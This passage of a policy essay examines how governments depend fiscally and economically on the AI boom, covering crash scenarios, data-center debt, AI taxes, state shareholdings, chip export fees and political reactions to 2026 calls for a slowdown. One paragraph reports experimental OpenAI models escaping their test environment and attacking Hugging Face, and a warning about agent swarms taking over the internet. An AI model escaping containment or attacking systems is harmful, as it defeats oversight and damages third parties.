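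Rising share prices may have supplied a good part of recent growth by increasing household spending. Bigot and Espic, economists at France's central bank, assumed a wealth effect of 2.7 cents per dollar of wealth and estimated that rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Consumer spending is about 68% of GDP, so this is roughly 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth, before subtracting the imported goods that shareholders bought. EPI estimates that AI investment and spending due to higher share prices together add more than a percentage point to growth, and it considers the spending more important. Both estimates include gains on shares that have little to do with AI.

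### What a crash would cost

Baker works through an example in which share prices fall by 30%. American shares are worth about $80 trillion, so shareholders would lose $24 trillion. If they spend 3 cents less for each dollar they lose, consumer spending drops by $720 billion a year, or a little over 2% of GDP. Baker thinks this drop, together with the end of the AI investment boom, would almost certainly cause a recession. With Furman's figure of 1 cent, spending drops by $240 billion a year, or about 0.7% of GDP, which the economy could probably absorb.

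Mitra and Rapach (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, modelled larger falls in the S&P 500, of 25%, 35% and 50%, in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*. The index has fallen by more than 25% five times since the mid-twentieth century. In their model, each of these declines causes a drop in consumer spending that is large compared with past downturns. They also found that spending has become more sensitive to the stock market over time.

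The table applies Baker's method to the same scenarios.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Lost spending at 1 cent | Lost spending at 3 cents | Lost spending at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $20 trillion | $200 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| 30% | $24 trillion | $240 billion | $720 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 35% | $28 trillion | $280 billion | $840 billion | $1.4 trillion |
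| 50% | $40 trillion | $400 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2 trillion |

These figures are probably too high, since foreign investors own part of the $80 trillion and would cut back mostly in other countries. Households also take time to adjust, so the full loss might not occur in the first year.

Chinn is much less worried than Baker, mainly because he considers a smaller fall in share prices. Shareholders lost about $3 trillion in one week in early November 2026. If people spend 2.6 cents less a year for each dollar they lose, consumption would fall by about $80 billion a year, or less than 0.4%. Chinn expects growth to stay positive even if share prices do not recover. He adds that a disorderly fall would create uncertainty, which could also make people and companies spend less.

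A restraint on AI might cause a smaller fall than Baker's. Seven technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500. If a restraint halved their value and did not affect other companies, the market would fall by about 17%, shareholders would lose around $13 trillion, and spending would drop by $130 billion to $400 billion. Other companies would probably lose value too, especially those that make electrical equipment or expect AI to cut their costs.

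Share prices can also fall without governments acting. In autumn 2026 scandals involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unsettled investors, and by mid-November the S&P 500 was about 5% below its recent high, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026). If AI shares are overpriced, much of this wealth will disappear whether or not governments restrain AI. Restraining AI would then make the loss come sooner, and the government that did so would get the blame.

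### Who owns the shares

Shares make up 31% of American households' net worth, up from 26% at the height of the dot-com boom in 2000. Share ownership has spread over the past four decades (Morelli, 2026, *Has Broader Stock Market Participation Changed How Interest Rates Affect the Economy?*). More than half of American families now own some shares, mostly through retirement accounts.

The richest tenth of households own close to 90% of household-held shares and do much of the country's spending. Pringle (2026), in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, reports that the economist Mark Zandi thinks growth depends on well-off consumers, who in turn depend on high share prices. Rich households would therefore bear most of the losses in a crash, but waiters and builders could lose their jobs when the rich spent less. Politicians would hear from both groups, and from millions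 of people with small retirement accounts.

Public pension funds give state and local governments their own stake in share prices. These funds hold more than $6 trillion for teachers, police officers and other public employees, roughly 40% of it in shares. Most promise a fixed pension, so when share prices fall, pensioners still get their money and the government has to make up the loss.

If share prices fall by 30%, a pension fund with $100 billion, including $40 billion of shares, loses $12 billion. Repaying that over 20 years at 7% interest would require about $1.1 billion a year in extra government contributions. Pension funds usually phase in such increases over several years. In California, the increases would begin while the state was still collecting less capital gains tax because of the same crash.

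Governments outside the United States also have wealth tied to AI. For example, Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large amounts of stock in American technology companies. Norway could lose far more from US restrictions on AI than from any its own parliament might pass.

### The debt behind the data centers

Companies first funded the investment boom from their own profits, but they now borrow heavily. The Federal Reserve examined this borrowing in its November 2026 financial stability report. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Such debt made up 31% of the bonds issued in 2026 by financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6% in 2023.

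The seven largest companies involved have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts. Over $1 trillion of this is for leases that haven't started yet, many of them on data centers still under construction. The rest is mostly guarantees, and contracts that require a company to pay for something whether or not it uses it. The $3 trillion overstates what the companies owe in today's money because it counts payments due many years from now at full value. A 15-year lease at $10 billion a year counts as $150 billion, but at 6% interest it equals a debt of about $97 billion.

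Some guarantees would cost a chip designer the most when its own sales are weak. Suppose a small AI company borrows $80 million to buy chips, and the designer promises the lender that the chips will still be worth $50 million in three years. If the AI company fails and the chips sell for only $20 million, the designer has to pay the other $30 million. Lenders will accept a weaker borrower on these terms. But used chips lose value when demand for AI is poor, which is also when the designer sells fewer new ones.

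Chip designers also invest in AI companies that then buy their chips. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, argues that the complexity of such financing can make a market fall worse, because investors don't know who will bear the losses.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI boom. That figure covers lending to large technology companies and electric utilities, most of which would survive a crash. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and the banks recovered half of that, the banks would lose about $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase earned in 2024. The Federal Reserve still describes the banking system as sound and resilient, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in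 Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lending funds hold most of the riskier debt. Regulators know less about some of these lenders than about banks. In a survey that autumn of 23 people at banks, investment funds and similar firms, 87% named AI as a serious risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring.

Debt makes a sudden restraint on AI more dangerous than the stock-market figures suggest. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer without leaving them in debt, but a developer with an empty data center still has to repay its loan. If it can't, the lender may stop lending to other businesses too, as happened across the economy in 2008. AI debt is much smaller than the mortgage debt behind that crisis, but it is growing fast, so the damage a sudden stop would do is probably increasing every year.

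### How much would stopping AI cost?

Even if Sacks's 75% figure were correct, stopping AI would not halt the economy. If AI investment had stayed level in the first quarter instead of rising, the economy would have grown at a rate of about 0.5% instead of 2%. GDP would have shrunk only if AI investment had fallen.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI investment is running at $1 trillion a year, two-thirds of it pays for imports, and a ban on training larger models cuts it in half. American production falls by about $167 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. If the ban also causes Baker's 30% fall in share prices, consumer spending drops by between $240 billion and $720 billion, depending on which estimate of the wealth effect is right. The total loss is between 1.2% and 2.7% of GDP.

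At the low end, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2.5% still grows by more than 1%. At the high end, it shrinks slightly, which would probably count as a mild recession; by comparison, American GDP fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–09. Defaults and job losses could make the damage worse than calculated here, while lower interest rates and a recovery in homebuilding could reduce it. Companies could also keep using the AI models they already have.

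A government might worry more about the growth it would miss later. So far AI has not made American workers dramatically more productive. Baker expected productivity growth of slightly over 2% in the third quarter, below the pace of the 1990s technology boom. But if better AI would eventually add one percentage point a year to growth, a two-year pause would leave the economy about 2% smaller than it would have been, for as long as the faster growth lasted. That is around $660 billion a year at today's GDP, and unlike the cost of a recession, the loss would not end after two or three years.

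Nobody knows whether AI will raise growth by one percentage point, by ten or hardly at all, so how much growth is at stake for a government depends heavily on what its officials believe. An official who accepts Sacks's claims has a strong reason to oppose restraints on AI, even though the claims are exaggerated.

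## Whether taxing or owning AI would deepen the dependence

A government can share AI's profits with the public by taxing the industry or owning part of it. The US federal government collects little tax from AI developers today, so either step could raise a lot of money for people who lose their jobs to AI. Either would also give the government a stronger reason to want the industry to grow.

Suppose AI companies sell $500 billion of services a year and a government taxes those sales at 10%. It collects $50 billion and spends it on health care. Its safety agency then proposes a rule that would cut AI sales by 30%. The rule would have cost the government little revenue directly before the tax, but now it would cost $15 billion a year, which gives the health ministry the same reason as the finance ministry to oppose it.

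A government that left AI untaxed would still have a stake in the industry, because restricting AI could slow growth and reduce share prices. How much a tax or shareholding would add to that stake depends on what determines the revenue.

### What the revenue would depend on

The table compares the main proposals under the assumption that a government bans the training of larger models but lets companies keep selling the ones they have.

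| Measure | What the revenue depends on | Effect of the ban on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per token | How much text people pay models to process | Small at first |
| Tax on AI companies' revenue | Subscriptions and other sales | Small at first |
| Data-center tax | Buildings, computers or electricity | A fall within a year or two, as construction slows |
| Fee on chip exports | Chips sold abroad | Small, unless the buyers' countries also ban training |
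| Shares in AI companies | Share prices and dividends | An immediate loss |
| Public wealth fund | Whatever the fund owns | An immediate loss if it holds mostly AI shares, a smaller one if it holds many kinds of asset |

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies pay a tax on tokens, set as a percentage of what they charge. The tax would apply only to final purchases, not to purchases by businesses that use the AI to make their own products.

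A percentage tax and a fixed charge per token give a treasury different incentives on safety rules. Suppose a government requires a second model to check every answer, which raises prices by 5% and reduces use by 3%. The percentage tax then brings in almost 2% more, because 1.05 × 0.97 is about 1.02, while the fixed charge brings in 3% less.

The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a fixed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Companies were processing about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month for business customers in late 2025, according to the blogger ranbeer, so a charge of 50 cents would have raised about $9 billion a year, or 0.2% of federal revenue. But token prices keep falling, and a 50-cent charge that is a 5% tax when a million tokens cost $10 becomes a 100% tax when they cost 50 cents. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, raises this problem and adds that American customers could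 switch to foreign providers. The government could cut the charge as prices fell, but raising the same amount would then require people to use more and more tokens.

Irwin and colleagues see it as an advantage that each country would collect the tax on its own residents' AI use, even if the models run elsewhere. This would help countries that have no AI companies to tax. It would also give many of them a fiscal stake in AI for the first time. Argentina, for example, would lose revenue if the United States restricted American AI companies.

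Revenue from data-center taxes depends more on construction and power use. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax on data centers' electricity, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Gordon and Patel report that Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise on new data centers to help the communities and workers they affect. Committing the money to a popular cause makes a tax easier to pass, but it also means more people would object if the revenue fell.

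Faivre and Cen suggest taxing AI to pay for its oversight, which they say would give regulators a steady source of revenue. That revenue would stay steady only as long as the industry did, so a regulator that relied on it could lose part of its budget by restraining the companies it oversees.

Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The United States could therefore tax AI well before it agrees on how to restrain it, and the revenue would then be at risk in every later debate about safety.

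### Shares in AI companies

Share prices respond to a restraint faster than tax revenue does because they reflect the profits investors expect many years from now. A government already has a claim on those profits through corporate tax. If an AI company earns $100 and pays the standard American rate of 21%, the Treasury gets $21. If the government also owns 5% of the company, its share of the remaining $79 is worth about $4. The shareholding adds less than a fifth to the government's claim, but it has a market price, so everyone can see how much value it loses when a restraint is proposed.

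In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a 5% stake, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the other leading AI companies do the same. President Trump had said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part in the plan.

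Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. It would give the public half of each company, according to a New York Times column that TaxProf Blog excerpted.

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. At that value, the 5% stake in Altman's proposal would be worth $75 billion, and the 50% stake in Sanders's would be worth $750 billion. If a restraint halved the share price, the government would lose $37.5 billion under Altman's proposal and $375 billion under Sanders's, from this one company. Half-ownership would also give the government more control, so it could restrain the company from inside without passing a law. State tobacco companies are a discouraging precedent, since China's government fully controls its cigarette maker and still has not banned smoking indoors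 nationwide.

### What the US government already owns

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It paid with $5.7 billion of grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a military chip programme, according to Quartz (2026). Trump later said he should have asked for more.

The value of the US government's stake in Intel has swung widely. It was about $36 billion on 24 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), and more than $50 billion in May. By late July it was $42 billion, according to *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026), on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. These gains do not pay for public services unless the government sells shares, and US budget rules make them hard to show in the public accounts. The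 government therefore has wealth at stake in Intel, but its budget hardly depends on the company.

The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most matters, which limits its control of the company but not its interest in the share price. Court filings in a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that officials told Intel the stake was not up for negotiation, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Intel therefore does not seem to have offered the shares to gain influence.

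By October 2026 the US government owned shares in about 40 companies, including mining and quantum-computing firms. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that no agency publishes an official list. Voters therefore can't easily check whether a government decision affects a company it partly owns. In December Trump said of taking a stake in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, "maybe I should do it".

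Owning shares in a company does not always stop the federal government from regulating it. During the financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company, and it lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its shares, according to Fortune (2025). In 2012, while it still owned about a third of General Motors, the government adopted much stricter fuel-economy rules. The company supported those rules, however, so they were a fairly easy test of whether the government would regulate a company it partly owned.

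### The government's cut of chip sales to China

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China because they could help its military and its AI companies. In 2025 the government began asking for a share of the revenue from sales it allowed. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip that April, then allowed them after Nvidia and its rival AMD reportedly agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from such sales. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, has since told Congress that he informed the administration Nvidia would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the charge, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20 chips under the licences it received in August 2025, so the government's share would come to only about $9 million.

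The government set a higher rate for the more powerful H200. Jensen Huang was Nvidia's chief executive when the deal was made and stepped down in November 2026. He told lawmakers that December that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang proposed 15%, and Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the 25% as an import tariff, probably because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

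The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips to Chinese companies. Few had arrived by July 2026, but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Twenty-five percent of that is $600 million, or about 0.01% of a year's federal revenue. In November, a day after the government issued tighter export rules, Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments.

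The fee could have become much larger. Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. If Nvidia had captured all of it and paid 25%, the government would have collected $25 billion, or 0.5% of federal revenue, which is close to the share that tobacco duties provide in Britain.

An export fee creates a more direct conflict than any other measure in the table, because the government earns money only when it relaxes the restriction. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected in 2025 that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue". A fee can reduce chip sales compared with free trade, but the alternative here was a ban.

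### Gulf funds

Some Gulf governments have invested in AI companies, partly to prepare for lower oil revenue. MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026.

These holdings are small next to the funds' other assets. One percent of Anthropic was worth $15 billion when the company listed, while Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund alone had more than $900 billion in 2024. AI shares probably make a petrostate less dependent on any single industry, but they give it a reason to oppose restraints on AI as well as oil. Gulf governments have little power to regulate American AI developers, so they would be more likely to oppose restraints in international negotiations, as Saudi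 Arabia has done over climate change.

### Could a state live on AI?

Some writers fear that AI revenue could eventually change how governments treat their own citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AI to oil. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a broader argument about economies, cultures and states. As it concerns public revenue, the reasoning has five steps:

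1. AI does more of the work, so wages make up a smaller share of national income.
2. Taxes on wages bring in less.
3. The government replaces them with revenue from AI.
4. It no longer needs most citizens to work, so it has less reason to listen to them.
5. It serves them less well.

Economists disagree about whether AI will replace workers on this scale. The American economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that it will happen too quickly for governments to handle and thinks existing taxes on income and consumption would still work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

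If wages do shrink, the loss of tax follows almost automatically. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise:

maximum labor tax ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε × (1 − α)]

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, labor taxes can raise at most 46% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 80%, the limit falls to 18%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public finance in the age of AI* that AI could eventually erode consumption taxes as well.

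Taxes on labor provide about three-quarters of US federal revenue. If revenue from labor taxes fell by half and the government replaced all of the loss with taxes on AI, about 37.5% of its revenue would come from AI. That is less than the 55% Saudi Arabia gets from oil, but close to Luciani's threshold for a rentier state, which is 40% of revenue from outside sources. A restraint on AI that cut AI revenue by 30% would then reduce total federal revenue by about 11%.

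The loss might be smaller in practice. If the restraint led employers to hire people again, taxes on their wages would replace some of the missing AI revenue, though less of it if people had lost the skills to do their old jobs or their employers had closed. An oil exporter has no similar source of replacement revenue, because nobody's wages rise when the world burns less oil.

The government may also fail to replace the lost wage taxes. AI companies can move profits to low-tax countries, and businesses can run free models on their own computers, where a tax on tokens would be hard to enforce. The state would then be poor, still need its citizens' money and struggle to raise it, which is a different danger from the one Drago and Laine describe.

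### Would it stop serving its citizens?

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because people's work brings them revenue. A government funded by oil can neglect schools without losing much revenue, and AI could make this possible almost everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues add that states have needed people as soldiers, police and officials. AI could take over those jobs too, and citizens could gradually lose influence even if no AI system rebelled.

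Whether the government still needs its citizens depends partly on what it taxes. A tax on chips sold abroad brings in money even if its citizens are poor. A tax on AI services that households buy brings in money only if households have money to spend. But if those households have no wages and live on government payments, the state pays out $100 to get back perhaps $10 in tax, so they are a net cost to it.

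Irwin and colleagues support the claim that such governments neglect people by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which both have high average incomes. Saudi citizens cannot, however, vote out their government. The comparison with oil therefore supports a narrower fear, that people could live comfortably on AI revenue but have little power to object if the government took the benefits away.

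Institutions that exist before the money arrives may prevent this, as Norway's democracy seems to have done. But Norway also had 27 years between discovering its first big oil field in 1969 and making the first deposit in its savings fund in 1996. AI revenue could arrive much faster.

People also keep their votes when they stop earning. Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence against the idea that governments serve only people whose work they need. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that pensioners live among workers, and that an election binds a government only if officials and soldiers will refuse to help it ignore the result. If AI did those jobs, there might be nobody to refuse. That worry is serious, but it comes from replacing officials and soldiers and would arise even if AI paid no tax.

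Irwin and colleagues use the fear of disempowerment to argue for taxing tokens early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. An early tax would make governments rely on AI revenue sooner, which appears to conflict with that argument. But if AI had replaced most wages, a government that didn't tax it would have little money for anyone, and people without jobs would have no support. In that case the dependence is worth accepting. An early law could also commit the money to citizens while they still have the power to insist on it.

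### Designs that weaken the stake

A government can tax AI without spending the money straight away. Suppose it puts the $50 billion a year from the earlier example into a fund that invests in other industries, and spends 3% of the fund's value each year, much as Norway does with its oil income. The rule that cuts AI revenue by 30% would reduce the next year's budget by only $450 million. After ten years the yearly loss would reach about $4.5 billion, compared with the $15 billion a year that the government would lose immediately if it spent the tax as it came in.

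The drawback is that the fund would pay out very little at first. It would provide $1.5 billion in its first year, compared with $50 billion if the government spent the tax directly, and workers who lost their jobs that year would need help before the fund had grown. The US government already runs large deficits, so it would also have to borrow more to save. At 4% interest, each $50 billion it saved would add $2 billion to its yearly interest bill, though the fund's returns might cover that.

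If a public fund receives shares in AI companies, it can sell them and buy a wider range of assets. A $100 billion fund that holds only AI shares loses $50 billion when they halve in value. If they make up a fifth of the fund, it loses $10 billion, plus whatever it loses on other companies' shares as a result. Diversifying also means giving up gains when AI does well. If the government had sold its Intel shares for $36 billion in April 2026, it would have missed gains of more than $14 billion at one point in May, although over half of that had disappeared by late July. Ordinary share funds would protect the government only partly, since they already hold so many technology shares.

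Paying the fund's income directly to citizens keeps it out of the government's budget but gives voters a financial stake in it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and its politicians find the dividend very hard to cut. The fund holds many kinds of assets, so a fall in oil prices doesn't immediately reduce the payment. If a fund paid dividends from AI shares alone, every household would have a reason to oppose restraints on AI that lowered its dividend.

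Another option is to fix the total that an industry must pay. Tobacco companies fund the FDA's regulation of tobacco through fees totaling $712 million a year. The total stays the same when people smoke less, and the FDA divides it among the companies according to their market shares. An AI safety agency funded this way could slow the industry without cutting its own budget. But inflation erodes a fixed total unless legislators raise it, and the remaining companies have to pay more when others close. A fixed total would also be a poor way to share AI's profits, because the public would get no more if those profits grew.

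Ohio uses a similar idea for electricity. Faivre and Cen explain that large data centers there must pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they have reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If AI slows down, the companies will still cover most of the cost of the power lines built for them, so other customers will have less reason to want the data centers to stay busy. Such contracts also discourage some companies from building data centers.

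A government can also charge a company for the harm it is expected to cause instead of for how much it sells. Suppose experts estimate that training a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The government charges the company the expected damage, which is $100 million. If the company makes the model ten times safer, the charge falls to $10 million. The government loses $90 million of revenue, but expected damage falls by the same amount. The company owes nothing extra for selling more of a safe product.

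The revenue from such a charge would be small and unpredictable and would shrink if the charge worked, so it could not pay for permanent programmes. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which governments should forbid rather than price. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to collect the money in advance, because no company could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster afterwards. Nobody can yet estimate those risks well enough to say whether the right charge for a particular model is $1 million or $10 billion.

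## Does the stake hold governments back from restraining AI?

If AI companies did badly, California would lose tax revenue, and the US federal government would face slower growth and a fall in household wealth. Many people expect this to make governments reluctant to restrain AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Governments gain revenue, growth or household wealth from AI.
2. Restraining AI would cost them some of that gain.
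3. The loss would be large and hard to replace.
4. Officials act on this, and restrain AI less than they would if they had nothing to lose.

The first premise is true of both governments. The third is plausible for a sudden restraint, because AI is growing fast and governments have found it easiest to give up revenue from industries already in decline. The second and fourth are more doubtful, because some restraints would cost a government almost nothing, and officials who reject a costly one may have other reasons for doing so.

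### What different restraints would cost

Requiring companies to test their models adds expense and delays new products. Limiting the training of the most capable models reduces chip purchases and data center construction, but companies can keep selling the models they already have. Limiting the use of existing models, such as by banning AI in hiring decisions, cuts sales immediately.

Share prices respond differently because they depend on expected future profits. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year from its existing models, and investors who want a 10% return value it at $400 billion. If they expected that profit to stay the same forever, they would value the company at $100 billion. They value it higher because they expect better models to earn much more.

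| Restraint | Profit lost in the first year | Fall in the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that delay every new model by six months | None | $14 billion |
| A limit on use that permanently removes a fifth of the profit from existing models | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| A ban on training better models | None | $300 billion |

The training ban doesn't block any current sales, but it removes three-quarters of the company's value. A government that taxed only current profits would at first lose revenue only from the limit on use. California, which taxes stock-based pay and capital gains, would lose the most from the training ban.

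The testing rule would cost more than $14 billion if investors took it as a sign of stricter rules to come. If they thought a training ban had become five percentage points more likely, the company would lose another $15 billion. But a testing rule could also raise the company's value by making a disaster less likely. Erik Kratz, an investment manager quoted in Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), thought a credible safety framework would make long-term spending on data centers easier to finance. The second premise is therefore strong for training limits but may be false for some testing rules.

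### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies, including his own, to slow down. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

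EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* describes three steps that Amodei proposed. First, companies would let in independent safety reviewers. Democratic countries would then agree on common standards. Eventually there would be global agreements, with strict limits on chip exports to countries and companies that refused to prioritize safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

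AI shares fell around the world when markets opened on Monday, 14 September. In South Korea, SK Hynix lost more than 6% and Samsung more than 4%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese company and one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10%. In New York, Nvidia closed down 3.3% and two memory-chip makers fell by about 5%, but a fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost only 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

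Shares in some of the biggest chip buyers rose that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Gil Luria, an analyst, explained that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centers and profit from the ones they have. A slowdown would therefore hurt South Korea's tax revenue, which depends on chip sales, more directly than it would hurt tax revenue from Microsoft's or Alphabet's profits.

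Investors had other worries that day. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had touched 5%, and many expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. But these would normally hurt most companies, so they do not easily explain why chipmakers fell while their largest customers rose. The calls for a slowdown probably caused much of that difference.

The immediate cost to the economy was tiny. If all American shares had fallen by 0.5%, shareholders would have lost about $400 billion. If they spent 3 cents less for each dollar lost, consumer spending would have fallen by $12 billion a year, or 0.04% of GDP.

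But a small fall in share prices does not mean that an actual slowdown would be cheap. The fall depends on how much more likely investors think a slowdown has become, as well as on how much it would cost:

fall in share price = rise in the probability of a slowdown × loss if it happens

Nvidia's 3.3% fall could mean that investors thought a slowdown had become only ten percentage points more likely but would cost the company a third of its value. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no company had announced it would stop training models. Reuters reported that the main American indexes were still only about 2% below their record highs.

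Amodei's essay also predicted that AI would soon become much more capable, which was good news for investors. Yglesias points out that people who worry about AI safety and people who are very optimistic about AI agree on this, and that the worriers' investment advice to him, such as buying Nvidia shares, has mostly been optimistic. Some investors may have bought shares because of this prediction, which would have hidden part of the expected cost of a slowdown. One day's prices are therefore weak evidence about the second premise, though they give a better idea of which companies would lose the most.

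### What Trump said and did

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown while visiting Ireland, the day before American markets reacted, so the fall in share prices did not cause his refusal. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to Garekar. On the Monday he wrote six social media posts calling the dangers of AI a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

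Trump also gave an economic reason, calling AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). In the same posts he complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finnish data centers, but Stan notes that Trump cited no company statement giving permits as the reason. Charles Lindblom's theory of why governments avoid upsetting business predicts this kind of worry about companies investing elsewhere.

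He had used similar language before the calls for a slowdown. *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026) reported that in August, when many communities were fighting new data centers, he warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." In September he claimed that opposition to data centers had largely failed once communities saw the salaries and the tax revenue. There he was appealing to local governments' fiscal stake, whereas his other statements concern national growth.

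His actions have been less consistent. On 21 May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way". NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026) reported that he also mentioned the "tremendous" number of jobs AI was bringing. The order he signed in June let companies decide whether the government could review their new models.

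But in the same month his administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around the models' cybersecurity protections. It used export-control law because the United States has no law on AI safety. The ban is the best evidence against a strong version of the fourth premise, since an administration that could not accept losing AI growth would not have imposed it. But the ban affected only one company, and the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so it was a much easier decision than restraining the whole industry.

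David Sacks made the economic argument more openly than Trump. While still the president's AI adviser, Sacks met technology executives and lawmakers and attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth", according to Bove. Yglesias thinks the administration became the industry's "greatest friend" because it believed growth would collapse without data centers, a choice he calls "politically bizarre". Opposing restraint was a political liability. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times and Siena College survey in which 61% of likely voters, including 47% of Republicans, opposed building data centers for AI.

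### The order against state AI laws

In November 2025 Trump argued for a single federal standard on AI and complained that state rules threatened to undermine a "Major Growth 'Engine'", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered too burdensome.

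In the order, Trump argued that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. He credited his administration's removal of regulations with trillions of dollars of investment and said the country was in a race with its adversaries. He also objected that some state laws would force developers to build ideological bias into their models. Like the attorneys general's brief in the Philip Morris case, the order is a written statement of an economic motive from the time of the decision. That motive was national growth, and the order does not mention federal tax revenue.

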